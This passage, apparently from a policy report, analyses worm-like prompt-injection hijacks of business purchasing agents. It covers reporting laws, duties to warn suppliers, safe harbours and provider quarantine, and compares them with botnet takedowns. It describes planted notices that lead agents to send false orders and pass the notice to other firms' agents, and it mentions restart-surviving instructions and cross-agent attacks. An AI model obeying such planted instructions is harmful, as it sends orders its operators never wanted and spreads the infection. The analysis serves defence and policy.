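| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users | Authorities: 24 hours, then more detail by 72 hours. Users: no fixed deadline | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting; severe incidents affecting a product's security |
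| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large firms in listed sectors | National authority or response team; in some cases, recipients of the firm's services | Authority: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month. Recipients: without undue delay | Significant incidents; for recipients, also significant threats |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Firms that decide how personal data is used | Data protection authority; the people concerned, if the risk to them is high | Authority: 72 hours. People: without undue delay | Breaches of personal data |
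| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Makers of those models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Makers of those systems | National market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, sooner in the gravest cases | Serious incidents |
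| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger to life | Critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), once a final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure firms that the rule covers | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments |
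| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Listed companies | Investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Material cybersecurity incidents |

If A is a privately owned American company and no personal data leaked, it probably doesn't have to report the hijack to anyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the largest models, not to their customers. Even the maker of A's model would have nothing to report under SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or a risk of catastrophe. If A were listed on a stock exchange, it would have to decide whether the hijack mattered to investors, and a large company might reasonably conclude that a $900,000 dispute didn't matter to them.

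CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, could change this, but its reporting duty depends on a final rule from CISA. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered many machinery makers. Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the rule was still pending in late September 2026 and that important details were uncertain.

A would have more duties in the European Union. NIS2 lists machinery manufacturing as a sector, which includes packaging machines under the EU's industry classification. If A has at least 50 employees, the directive probably covers it. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, considerable damage to other people or firms, and C's loss would probably qualify. A would then have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.

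The agent's maker might also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act and tell the product's affected users, who could include any of A's suppliers that ran the same product. The duty to report an exploited vulnerability applies only if a malicious actor exploited it. If B's agent had merged the test notice into the quotation by mistake, the maker would have to report only if the hijack counted as a severe incident. An agent that runs entirely as an online service may fall outside the Act.

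American officials have issued voluntary guidance for agents that act on their own, but it mostly leaves out hijacks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and set up a channel through which outsiders can report problems. Its definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. The agencies treat an action caused by hostile prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. A's false orders would therefore fall outside the definition if B planted the notice, but might fall inside it if B's engineers left the notice there by accident, because there would then be no adversary. A would need to know what happened at B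 to tell whether the guidance applied.

### Does anyone have to warn the suppliers?

None of the laws in the table requires A to warn the forty suppliers merely because its agent may have infected theirs. They require notice to regulators, investors, customers, or people whose data leaked. Article 23 of NIS2 comes closest to requiring A to warn the suppliers.

Under that article, a firm must, where appropriate, notify the recipients of its services about a significant incident likely to disrupt those services. When a significant cyber threat may affect the recipients, the firm must tell them what they can do about it and, where appropriate, describe the threat. This second duty is a good model for agents because it requires practical advice and applies even if no damage has happened yet.

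But A's suppliers sell to A and are not recipients of its services. Under Article 23, A would have to warn the firms that buy its packaging machines, which may never have received the notice, but not the suppliers that did. The article works better when the firms share an intermediary. If A and its suppliers all used one online marketplace and the notice threatened the marketplace's users, the marketplace would have to advise them, because they all receive its services.

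A legislator could fix the mismatch by replacing "recipients of services" with everyone the hijacked agent messaged while it was infected. A would need a log of outgoing messages to identify them. C should be told too, even though it runs no agent, because a call from A on the first day would have reached C before it had cut much steel.

Ordinary civil law offers the suppliers only partial help. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recognises that anyone whose conduct has created a continuing risk has a duty to limit it, even if the conduct wasn't careless. That fits A's position, but the duty covers only physical harm. The German Civil Code is more promising. It requires the parties to a contract to consider each other's interests, and the same duty can arise during negotiations. A supplier could argue that A should have warned it about a danger hidden in A's request for a quotation.

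### For and against a duty to warn

The best argument for a duty to warn suppliers is speed, because each infected supplier's agent may soon write to others. If a warning leads half of the infected suppliers to clean their agents before those agents pass on the malicious notice, the spread slows as much as if every agent were half as likely to obey the notice. Firms may not act on such warnings, however. A report to a regulator can't slow the spread unless the regulator passes it on quickly, and the regulator would first have to ask A for the suppliers' names.

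Opponents worry about false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 incoming messages contains a real attack, and A's filter catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would then raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. If A wrote to forty suppliers after every alarm, it would send about 4,000 needless warnings for every forty useful ones, and the suppliers would soon stop reading them. A sensible duty would therefore start later than the filter's first alert, for instance when someone at A finds the notice in the agent's memory or an order that nobody at A wanted.

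A warning can also infect the agents that read it. If A emails its suppliers the text of the notice so that they can search for it, their agents may obey it. An attacker could also send a fake warning whose "cleaning instructions" plant a new infection. A should describe the notice without reproducing it in a form that an agent can read, and suppliers should confirm the warning with a person at A, though both precautions take a little time.

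A also has reason to fear that a warning will be used against it. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, and a letter admitting that A's agent infected its suppliers would be useful evidence for anyone suing A. If the letter wrongly blames B, B may sue as well. A could reduce both risks by giving only the facts a supplier needs: the dates of the messages, what to look for, and how to remove the infection.

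Finally, if someone at B planted the notice, a warning from A gives that person time to delete the records that would prove it. Several existing laws allow delays for this kind of reason. Listed American companies can delay disclosure if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and many states let police ask a company to postpone notices about leaked data. A could warn its forty suppliers at once and delay telling B for a day or two while it asks a court or the police to preserve B's records. But if B is another victim of the infection, its agent will keep sending the notice to customers in the meantime. Unless A has real evidence that someone at B planted the notice, it should probably tell B immediately.

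### Making it safe to speak up

Without a duty, how much a firm gains by keeping quiet depends on how likely its victims are to trace the infection. Take the earlier figure of 0.8 further hijacks for each hijacked agent, each costing a third party $900,000. The expected harm from the agents that A infects directly is then $720,000. Suppose that A would have to pay for all of it if anyone traced the infection to A, and that a prompt warning would prevent half of the harm. These are the expected costs to A:

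| What A does | Chance that victims trace the infection to A | Harm | Expected cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 10% | $720,000 | $72,000 |
| Keeps quiet | 60% | $720,000 | $432,000 |
| Warns its suppliers | 100% | $360,000 | $360,000 |

When tracing is unlikely, firm A saves $288,000 by staying silent, but the harm doubles. If the chance of tracing is above 50%, warning those affected costs it less than silence. Better tracing would therefore encourage firms to come forward even if the law on warnings stayed the same.

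A safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects firms that report, encourages warnings by making them less risky for the firm that gives them. For example, since the 1970s, American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA within ten days have usually avoided a penalty. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, and it protects pilots from the regulator's penalties but not from claims by injured passengers.

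Cybersecurity laws contain similar but narrower protections. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities must not in itself increase a firm's liability. Germany's data protection law generally stops officials from using a firm's breach report to fine it unless the firm consents. CIRCIA would keep the reports out of court, though C could still prove the same facts from A's ordinary logs. All of these laws protect reports to the authorities, but A is mainly worried about a letter to forty private companies.

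The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to what A needs. It shields American companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack with one another, if they follow its rules on removing personal information. That protection covers only the sharing itself, so A could still be sued for carelessly spreading the infection. The Act expressly creates no duty to share. It lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it about six weeks later for a short term, so A's lawyers would want to check that it was still in force before relying on it.

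A safe harbour for agents could go further and excuse A from harm that a supplier's agent causes after the supplier has received a clear warning and had time to act. The supplier is then better placed than A to prevent that harm, and the victims could still sue the supplier. C should keep its claim, because the warning came too late to help it. A should lose this protection if it planted the notice or waited weeks to report its suspicions.

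In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which include the largest AI developers, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That could help a developer learn quickly that a new kind of notice also hijacks its competitors' models. It does little for a packaging firm or a bearings supplier, which is not a member and may not know whom to call. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists sharing information about incidents and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

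## The case for making intermediaries act, and what internet providers achieved

The case for making intermediaries act rests on situations in which one company can see and stop what its customers haven't noticed. For example, A's warning has to reach forty suppliers, and each one that runs an agent then has to find the notice in that agent's memory and delete it. Suppose ten of them run agents, and eight of those rent their model from the same provider. That provider could search all eight accounts for the notice in an afternoon and pause the agents while their owners deleted it.

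### Paying for other people's wrongs

The case for making intermediaries act predates AI agents. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), Lichtman and Posner argued that internet providers should bear some liability when their customers spread viruses, whether deliberately or carelessly. They compared providers to employers, who pay when their delivery drivers run someone over on the job.

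Such liability isn't always needed. If the driver is easy to find, can pay for the accident and can bargain with the employer, the two will settle by contract who inspects the van and who bears the risk. The law has a reason to involve the employer when one of those conditions isn't met, especially if the employer is well placed to prevent accidents.

Lichtman and Posner thought internet providers passed this test. Virus writers are hard to find and could never pay for the damage, and suing careless computer owners one by one costs more than it recovers. Providers could in theory promise one another to police their customers, but thousands of companies would have to keep those promises up to date. A provider can also prevent harm, because it can notice that a home computer has started sending identical attachments to hundreds of people, telephone the customer, and slow or cut the connection.

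An intermediary's ability to prevent harm doesn't by itself justify requiring it to act. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers, but the loss of privacy and interference with genuine calls would probably do more harm than the crank calls.

The usual objection is that a liable provider would be too cautious. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), worried that providers would exclude some customers needlessly, because they don't capture the full value of what those customers do online. Lichtman and Posner answer that restaurants also benefit their neighbours, by drawing crowds, and nobody suggests exempting them from the health code in return. They add that society can subsidise connections if it wants more people online. Another worry is that customers would stop protecting themselves. Lichtman and Posner reply that courts can divide liability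 between provider and customer, as they do between drivers and careless pedestrians.

American law had moved the other way. In 1996 Congress declared that an online service is not the publisher of what its users supply, and in 2003 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a malicious program that reached an America Online customer through a chat room. A host that only carried B's quotation would rely on the same statute. The provider of A's model might find it harder to do so, because its own model wrote the orders to C.

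### Infected computers as a public health problem

Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president, made the case without relying on liability. In October 2010 he proposed a collective defence against botnets, modelled on public health. Firewalls and antivirus programs protect the people who use them, but an infected computer also endangers strangers, much as a person with a contagious disease does. Under the plan, internet providers would disconnect infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them (Schneier 2010, *The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers*).

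*Fight computer viruses like epidemics* (2011) suggested that computers might also carry health certificates to show that they had been checked for viruses. By then, internet providers no longer had to be the ones to do this job. *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy* (Charney, 2011) used a bank as an example of an organisation that could promote healthier devices.

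Schneier noted that some private networks already tested computers before admitting them, but he expected complications on the open internet. For example, the owner of a private network can set any conditions it likes, but an internet provider sells a connection that people may need for work or an emergency call.

B could ask for something like a health certificate before its agent opens a request from A's agent. A's model provider might certify that it had recently searched that agent's stored notes for known planted text. The search would miss planted text that nobody had reported yet, and a certificate that the agent issued about itself would be worthless.

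### How the clean-up programs worked

Several countries set up programs along these lines. Usually, researchers or security groups outside the internet provider ran decoy computers for attackers to infect, or servers that stood in for a botnet's command server and recorded which machines connected. From these they compiled lists of internet addresses and times. Only the provider knew which customer had been using an address at a given time, so they sent the lists to the provider, which told the customer about the infection and how to remove it. Some providers also quarantined customers, which the industry calls a "walled garden".

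*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), also called RFC 6561, sets out these methods for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards. Its advice is not binding. It distinguishes a strict walled garden, which blocks everything except a short list of sites, from a leaky one, which blocks only what seems malicious. *Use of a Walled Garden*, from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, requires a clear notice of the suspected problem.

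| Program | Who ran it | Who paid | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Cyber Clean Center (2006) | Two ministries, with internet providers and security firms | Mainly the government | Providers emailed customers a link to a free cleaning tool |
| Germany's botfrei (2010) | eco, the internet industry's association | Industry and the government | Providers notified customers; a website and call centre helped them |
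| Australia's iCode (2010) | The internet industry's association | Providers, using infection reports from a government agency | Providers contacted customers and could restrict their connections |
| US Anti-Bot Code of Conduct (2012) | An advisory council to the communications regulator wrote it | Providers | Providers promised some action on education, detection, notice, cleaning and sharing information |
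| Dutch AbuseHUB (2013) | An association of providers | Members, with government help to set it up | Pooled infection reports and passed them to the right provider |

Providers joined all five voluntarily, though sometimes under pressure. Australia's largest providers drafted their code under government pressure, according to *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010). US officials also raised the idea of a safe harbour for providers that followed good practice, according to comments sent to them by MAAWG (2011), the same industry group under its earlier name. Governments often helped pay for shared services such as call centres, but providers generally bore the cost of dealing with their own customers.

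### A few providers had most of the infections

Van Eeten and colleagues tested whether internet providers were the right place to intervene. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had used for real mail. Nearly everything it received was spam, most of it sent by botnets. Machines at 138 million internet addresses contacted the trap between 2005 and 2008. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of those addresses, and fifty for more than half. The fifty were mostly established companies that a government could easily find and talk to.

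Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in how many infected addresses they had, and even within one country the gap could be more than tenfold. This suggests providers had considerable freedom to do better or worse. Most were probably doing little. One provider with over four million customers said it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, it needed to contact more than 40,000.

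These figures count addresses, and one machine can use several over time. Some providers also block the channel that infected machines use to send spam, which hides infections without removing them. Neither problem is likely to explain a hundredfold gap. But evidence that providers can do more doesn't show that a national program will get them to do it.

### Did national centres speed up the cleaning?

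Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, looked for such an effect in the history of Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in late 2008. Defenders soon took control of most of the domains the worm contacted for instructions, and the attackers later abandoned it. After that, the number of infected machines still contacting those domains mostly reflected how quickly people cleaned them or threw them away.

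In the median country of the 62 studied, that number fell by 37% a year. Countries with national centres did no better than the others. If the centres had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about half the time (p = 0.54). Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

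Only a handful of countries had centres, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit. Much of Germany's response to Conficker came before botfrei opened. But participants in the German and Dutch programs said they had sent Conficker reports to the providers, which may have ignored them because a botnet without a controller seemed harmless. If so, that was short-sighted, because about 15% of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records, though address changes may inflate the overlap. A model provider could make the same mistake with an agent that passes on a planted notice but does no damage itself.

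Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained 78% of the variation in how high infections peaked, after allowing for how many people ran vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often switch off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies. This supports having the makers of agents change unsafe settings themselves instead of asking thousands of owners to do it.

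### Quarantine against email

The evidence for quarantine is much better. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that targets devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers. They randomly assigned 123 households to quarantine with an email, an email alone, or no notice for two weeks. Outside the randomised trial, they also followed the provider's business customers, who never received notices about such infections.

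| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no detectable difference. In later interviews, only half of the people in the email group remembered receiving one. Quarantine was hard to overlook because it blocked everything except 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, ask staff to release them, or wait thirty days.

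The groups were small, so the true benefit of quarantine could be well above or below 18 percentage points. Most of the cleaning happened without any notice, probably because Mirai disappears when the owner restarts the device. In laboratory tests, most cleaned devices caught Mirai again within an hour, but only 5 of 97 customers in an earlier group had a reinfection over five months. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

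Customers could fix the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera, but many also unplugged the right device. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial with 177 customers, in which 92% of notified users took at least one of the five recommended steps and only 24% took them all. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32%. Receiving the notice had a larger effect than following it closely.

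Quarantine also did some harm. Of the 137 quarantined customers Çetin and colleagues followed, 22 complained that they couldn't work, and some were running small businesses over a household connection. Six threatened to cancel their contracts. Few providers had a walled garden, because it costs money to run and they feared losing customers. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to impose some liability on providers to overcome this reluctance.

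### Writing to strangers about their servers

The alternative to using an intermediary is to write to owners directly, which researchers have tried on a large scale. In 2014 Zakir Durumeric and colleagues notified the operators of servers with Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. About 40% of those notified fixed the flaw within roughly a week, compared with 27% of a group not yet contacted. Heartbleed was in the news at the time, which may have made operators more willing to listen.

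Çetin and colleagues summarise several later experiments with less famous flaws, and the results were less encouraging. Detailed messages sent straight to network operators worked best, but even those had only a marginal effect overall. Many emails bounced. Letters, telephone calls and social media did slightly better, but not enough to justify the extra work. Owners of hacked websites responded better. In a study of more than 760,000 infected sites detected by Google, direct contact with the person running the site raised the likelihood of a clean-up by over 50%.

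Firms can easily miss or distrust an unexpected message from a stranger. A model provider that bills A every month has a working contact there, unlike a supplier three steps down the chain of infection. But the Mirai trial suggests that pausing the agent would work better than emailing A.

### Who could do the provider's job for agents

Several kinds of company are in a similar position to internet providers, and each sees something different. In the table, a gateway is a service that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each request.

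| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can do | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that its customers' agents read and write | Search for a known notice, warn customers, suspend accounts | Customers who have negotiated no logging |
| Cloud host | How much traffic an agent's machine sends, and where | Isolate or halt the machine | The content of encrypted messages |
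| Trading marketplace | Messages and orders between its members | Hold an order, suspend an agent | Dealings outside the marketplace |
| Marketplace for add-ons | The add-ons it distributes, and often who installed them | Withdraw an infected add-on | Notices that arrive in ordinary mail |
| Gateway | The actions a firm's agent requests through it | Block an action or ask for a signature | Whatever the agent does by another route |

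The model provider has the best view of a notice that spreads through business mail, while the internet provider, which mattered most for botnets, has one of the worst. An internet provider can spot an infected camera because the camera contacts thousands of unfamiliar machines, but A's agent sent only three orders and forty ordinary emails. Decoys would also work less well, because a purchasing agent writes mostly to firms it already deals with, whereas Mirai scans the internet at random and soon reaches a decoy.

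A cloud host is better placed to notice attacks on other companies' systems. For example, it might have spotted unusual traffic from the container that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face. But that attack was a break-in, not a hijack, and a host that watched only for such traffic would see nothing odd in A's orders.

By Lichtman and Posner's test, the case for holding intermediaries liable is weaker for A than it was for virus writers, because C knows who A is and A can pay. The case is stronger when the deploying firm is a plumber with little money. It is strongest when an infection spreads, because A won't spend $60,000 a year on a defence that mainly protects the victims of other firms' agents. A model provider that served every firm along the chain and was liable for all the harm would have good reason to pay for that defence.

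### Where the comparison fails

Some firms download a model and run it on their own machines, so no model provider sees what their agents read. A marketplace or gateway may still see part of the traffic, but a plumber running a free model on a laptop may use neither. Strict rules for model providers could also push some customers to run their own models or switch to laxer providers abroad. Lichtman and Posner address a similar problem with foreign internet providers, and argue that domestic ones can still clean up their own networks. That answer works less well if the firms with the weakest security are the ones that leave.

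Privacy is a harder problem for agents than it was for botnets. Lichtman and Posner suggested that internet providers could record the size and timing of messages but not their content. But a planted notice matters because of its content, and a provider that searched messages for one would be searching A's price negotiations and perhaps those of A's competitors. An automated search for the exact text of a known notice would be less intrusive, because staff would see only the matches, but it would miss reworded copies.

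The high cleaning rates for Mirai probably won't carry over to AI agents either. Restarting a camera removes Mirai, whereas the instructions in *AgentWorm* were designed to survive a restart. Conficker also survived restarts, so it may be a better guide to how long planted text would last if nobody intervened. The evidence for quarantine comes from households. The provider in the Mirai trial never quarantined its business customers, although their infections lasted longest.

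### The cost of stopping a healthy agent

Business customers also lose the most from a mistaken quarantine. Suppose a model provider serves 100,000 agents, of which 100 are hijacked. Its detector catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the healthy ones, about 500 agents. If each wrongly stopped agent costs its owner $2,000 before staff restore it, the mistakes cost about $1 million.

Whether the quarantine is worthwhile depends on what the 90 hijacked agents would have done. If one in ten would have caused a $900,000 loss like C's, stopping them saves $8.1 million. If only one in a hundred would have, it saves $810,000, and the quarantine does more harm than good. Nobody has the data to say which rate is closer to the truth.

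A leaky quarantine could make the mistakes much cheaper. The provider or the gateway could let a suspect agent keep reading quotations and drafting orders, but require a person at A to approve anything it sends. If that cut the cost of each mistake to $200, the total would fall to about $100,000, and the quarantine would be worthwhile even under the less favourable assumption. It would still protect C, as long as the person at A read the orders before approving them.

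Providers might still get the balance wrong, because they bear few of these costs. If it is liable, a provider that earns $2,000 a month from A would rather suspend A than risk paying for a $900,000 loss. This is a stronger form of Hamdani's objection. A subsidy, which Lichtman and Posner propose for keeping people online, wouldn't help the provider tell whether an agent has been hijacked. Without liability, the same provider would rather leave the agent running than annoy a customer, as most internet providers did.

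Van Eeten and colleagues describe a narrower rule for internet providers that Ross Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2008. A provider would owe fixed damages if it failed to act promptly on a request to remove an infected machine. A similar rule for agents would spare model providers from paying for hijacks they had no reason to suspect and limit what they owed for the ones they ignored. But a competitor could get A's agent suspended with a false report, so the provider would need time to check the evidence, and A would need a quick way to reach a person at the provider.

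## How botnets were taken down, and under what powers

The police forces and companies that take down botnets usually have no contract or other dealings with the owners of the infected machines, unlike an internet provider that quarantines its own customer, so they generally go to court first. Since 2010, judges have let them redirect the machines' traffic, send the machines commands and, more recently, delete files from the machines without asking the owners.

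### From redirecting traffic to altering files

Malware on an infected machine has to find its controller. It usually carries a list of domain names or internet addresses and contacts them at intervals to ask for orders. Engineers call these requests beacons. A takedown exploits them in up to three steps:

1. The authorities seize the command servers, or have the companies that manage domain names point the botnet's domains at another server.
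2. Infected machines then contact this substitute server, also called a sinkhole, which can record their addresses so that somebody can warn the owners.
3. The substitute server may also answer, using the malware's own commands to make it stop or delete itself.

These steps intrude on the owner to different degrees. Cutting off the controller leaves the machine unchanged, and the malware still runs but no longer receives orders. Sending the machine commands changes what it does, for example by stopping the malware until the next restart. Altering its files can remove the infection but could also break something.

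A command works only if the malware accepts it. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that Coreflood, an old botnet, did not check who was sending its commands. Many newer botnets check the sender before accepting a command.

### Microsoft's civil suits

In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a spam botnet. A federal court in Virginia granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue without hearing the other side. The order required VeriSign, the American company that manages .com names worldwide, to disable 277 of the botnet's domains. Because VeriSign's control is global, one American order could cut off machines in every country. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases, puts the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands.

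Rustock, a much bigger botnet, sent over 30 billion spam emails a day, at times 30% to 40% of the world's spam. To take it down in March 2011, Microsoft relied partly on trademark law, because Rustock's spam misused the company's name. That law lets a court order the seizure of counterfeit goods. US Marshals went with Microsoft's staff to hosting facilities in several cities and seized the command servers. Rustock went offline and did not return.

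Both suits only cut off the controller. Under later orders in several cases, a court-appointed monitor has let Microsoft seize new domains as the operators set them up, without bringing a new case each time. One such arrangement, against a Chinese espionage group, ran from December 2021 to June 2025.

### Sending messages and commands to infected machines

Dutch police went further in October 2010, when they seized 143 servers belonging to a botnet called Bredolab and used the botnet to put a program on the infected machines. The program opened a web page telling owners that their machines were infected and how to remove the infection. Some lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the police had run their own software on computers in many countries without asking the owners or those countries' courts.

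The US government acted against Coreflood six months later. According to The Register (2011), the botnet had infected more than two million Windows computers since 2002 and was stealing banking passwords. On 12 April 2011 the FBI seized five command servers under ordinary search warrants. A federal court in Connecticut also issued a restraining order under laws that let the government seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception of communications. The order let the FBI run a substitute server that sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop the malware, which no American court had allowed before. Coreflood tried to run again whenever a machine restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command.

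The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by 22 April, daily beacons had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% elsewhere. Machines abroad never received the stop command, so it can't explain most of the fall. The department gave two other reasons: Coreflood could not update itself without its servers, which gave antivirus companies time to learn to recognise the latest version, and many owners had received warnings. Beacons are a rough measure, because one machine may restart several times a day.

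The command that stopped Coreflood gave owners of infected computers time to respond. One hospital network found the malware on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and repair the damage without rushing to stop the computers from leaking data.

The FBI deleted Coreflood only with permission. It gave a consent form for removal to organisations it could identify from public records, and planned to send the uninstall command only to those that signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* later reported that the FBI had removed the malware from 19,000 computers and that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%.

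### A botnet without a central server

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no single command server that police could seize. Each infected machine kept a list of others and exchanged orders and updates with them. In 2014 investigators fed the machines false contacts until the machines could reach only computers the investigators controlled. In a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News, Brett Stone-Gross, a Dell researcher who helped the FBI, described this as taking control of the bots. The operation falls between cutting off the controller and commanding the machines, because the investigators changed the malware's contacts but did not order it to stop.

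Civil and criminal orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the redirection. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* reports an estimated 500,000 to one million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and more than $100 million in losses. It says that officers never looked at the content of anyone's computer or communications.

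In July 2014 the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were free of the criminals' control. But infections had fallen by only 31%, so more than two-thirds of the machines still depended on the substitute server to keep the criminals out. Conficker's slow decline showed that such dependence can last for years.

### One warrant for the whole country

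An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, but the police normally need a warrant to search a computer and take files from it. Until December 2016, a federal magistrate judge could generally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, and a large botnet has machines in most of them.

The limit had already caused trouble in the case of Playpen, a child abuse website that the FBI took over in 2015. The FBI used one warrant from Virginia to send a tracking program to the computers of the site's visitors. Such a program takes partial control of a computer and makes it report its address to the police, according to a guide for defence lawyers from the ACLU (2017), a civil liberties group. Several courts later held that the judge in Virginia had no power to authorise searches in other districts.

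The Supreme Court approved a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, and Congress let it take effect on 1 December 2016. Under the new Rule 41(b)(6)(B), one judge can authorise remote searches of computers across the country if three conditions hold:

- the police are investigating damage to computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act;
- somebody has damaged the computers without authorisation;
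- the computers are in five or more districts.

Malware itself counts as damage under the Act, so an infection helps bring the victim's computer within the warrant. In April 2017 the Justice Department used the new rule against another botnet, Kelihos, along with the kind of injunction it had obtained against Coreflood.

### Deleting files without asking

The new rule made the 2021 Exchange operation possible. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that hackers were breaking into Exchange, its email server software. The hackers left web shells, small scripts that let an intruder send further commands to a server. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained at the end of the month, according to the Justice Department (2021).

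In April 2021 a judge in Houston gave the FBI fourteen days to remove one hacking group's web shells from infected servers. Agents opened the shells with the shells' passwords, copied each one as evidence and instructed the server to delete it. In its affidavit, published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI argued that most owners of the servers still infected were unlikely to act, because the files were hard to find and some owners lacked the skill to remove them. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. But it did not notify the owners beforehand or obtain their consent, as TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* points out. The operation also did not fix the original software flaws or remove any other malware the hackers had installed.

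Police used a different method against Emotet, which installed other criminals' malware for a fee. Its infected machines regularly downloaded updates, and in January 2021 police outside the United States replaced an update on one of its servers with a file of their own. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers, so infected machines could contact only the police. The Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) reports that about 2,000 American computers had received the file by 19 February, out of more than 45,000 that appeared to be infected. Coverage was patchy because a machine received the file only if it was switched on and requested the update. In April the police software uninstalled Emotet but left any ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had installed.

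The foreign police were already changing files on American computers when the FBI asked for that warrant. The FBI asked for it only "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were working jointly.

PlugX was a spying tool that hackers working for the Chinese government had spread through USB sticks. French police gained access to its command server, and the French security company Sekoia.io had found that the malware included a command to delete itself. The command removes PlugX's files and startup settings, stops the program, and then deletes it and its folder. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* says that the FBI tested the command and found that it harmed no legitimate files. The Justice Department says the FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine successive warrants between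 August 2024 and January 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* adds that similar operations in ten countries sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 internet addresses. That is nearly eleven commands per address, perhaps because many machines shared an address or were reinfected. The command did not remove PlugX from infected USB sticks that were unplugged.

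These deletions affected only files the attackers had put there, but in 2024 the FBI also changed owners' own settings. Russian military hackers were using malware called Moobot to control home and small office routers. The FBI used the same malware to copy and delete stolen data, and then altered the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The Justice Department describes this change as reversible, but an owner with a good reason to manage the router remotely would have lost that access until they changed the rules back.

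### What owners heard, and when

| Operation | How owners were to learn of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bredolab, 2010 | A web page that the police program opened on the infected machine | During the operation |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Notices through internet providers; direct contact from the FBI for organisations it could identify | Within days of the seizure, and before any deletion |
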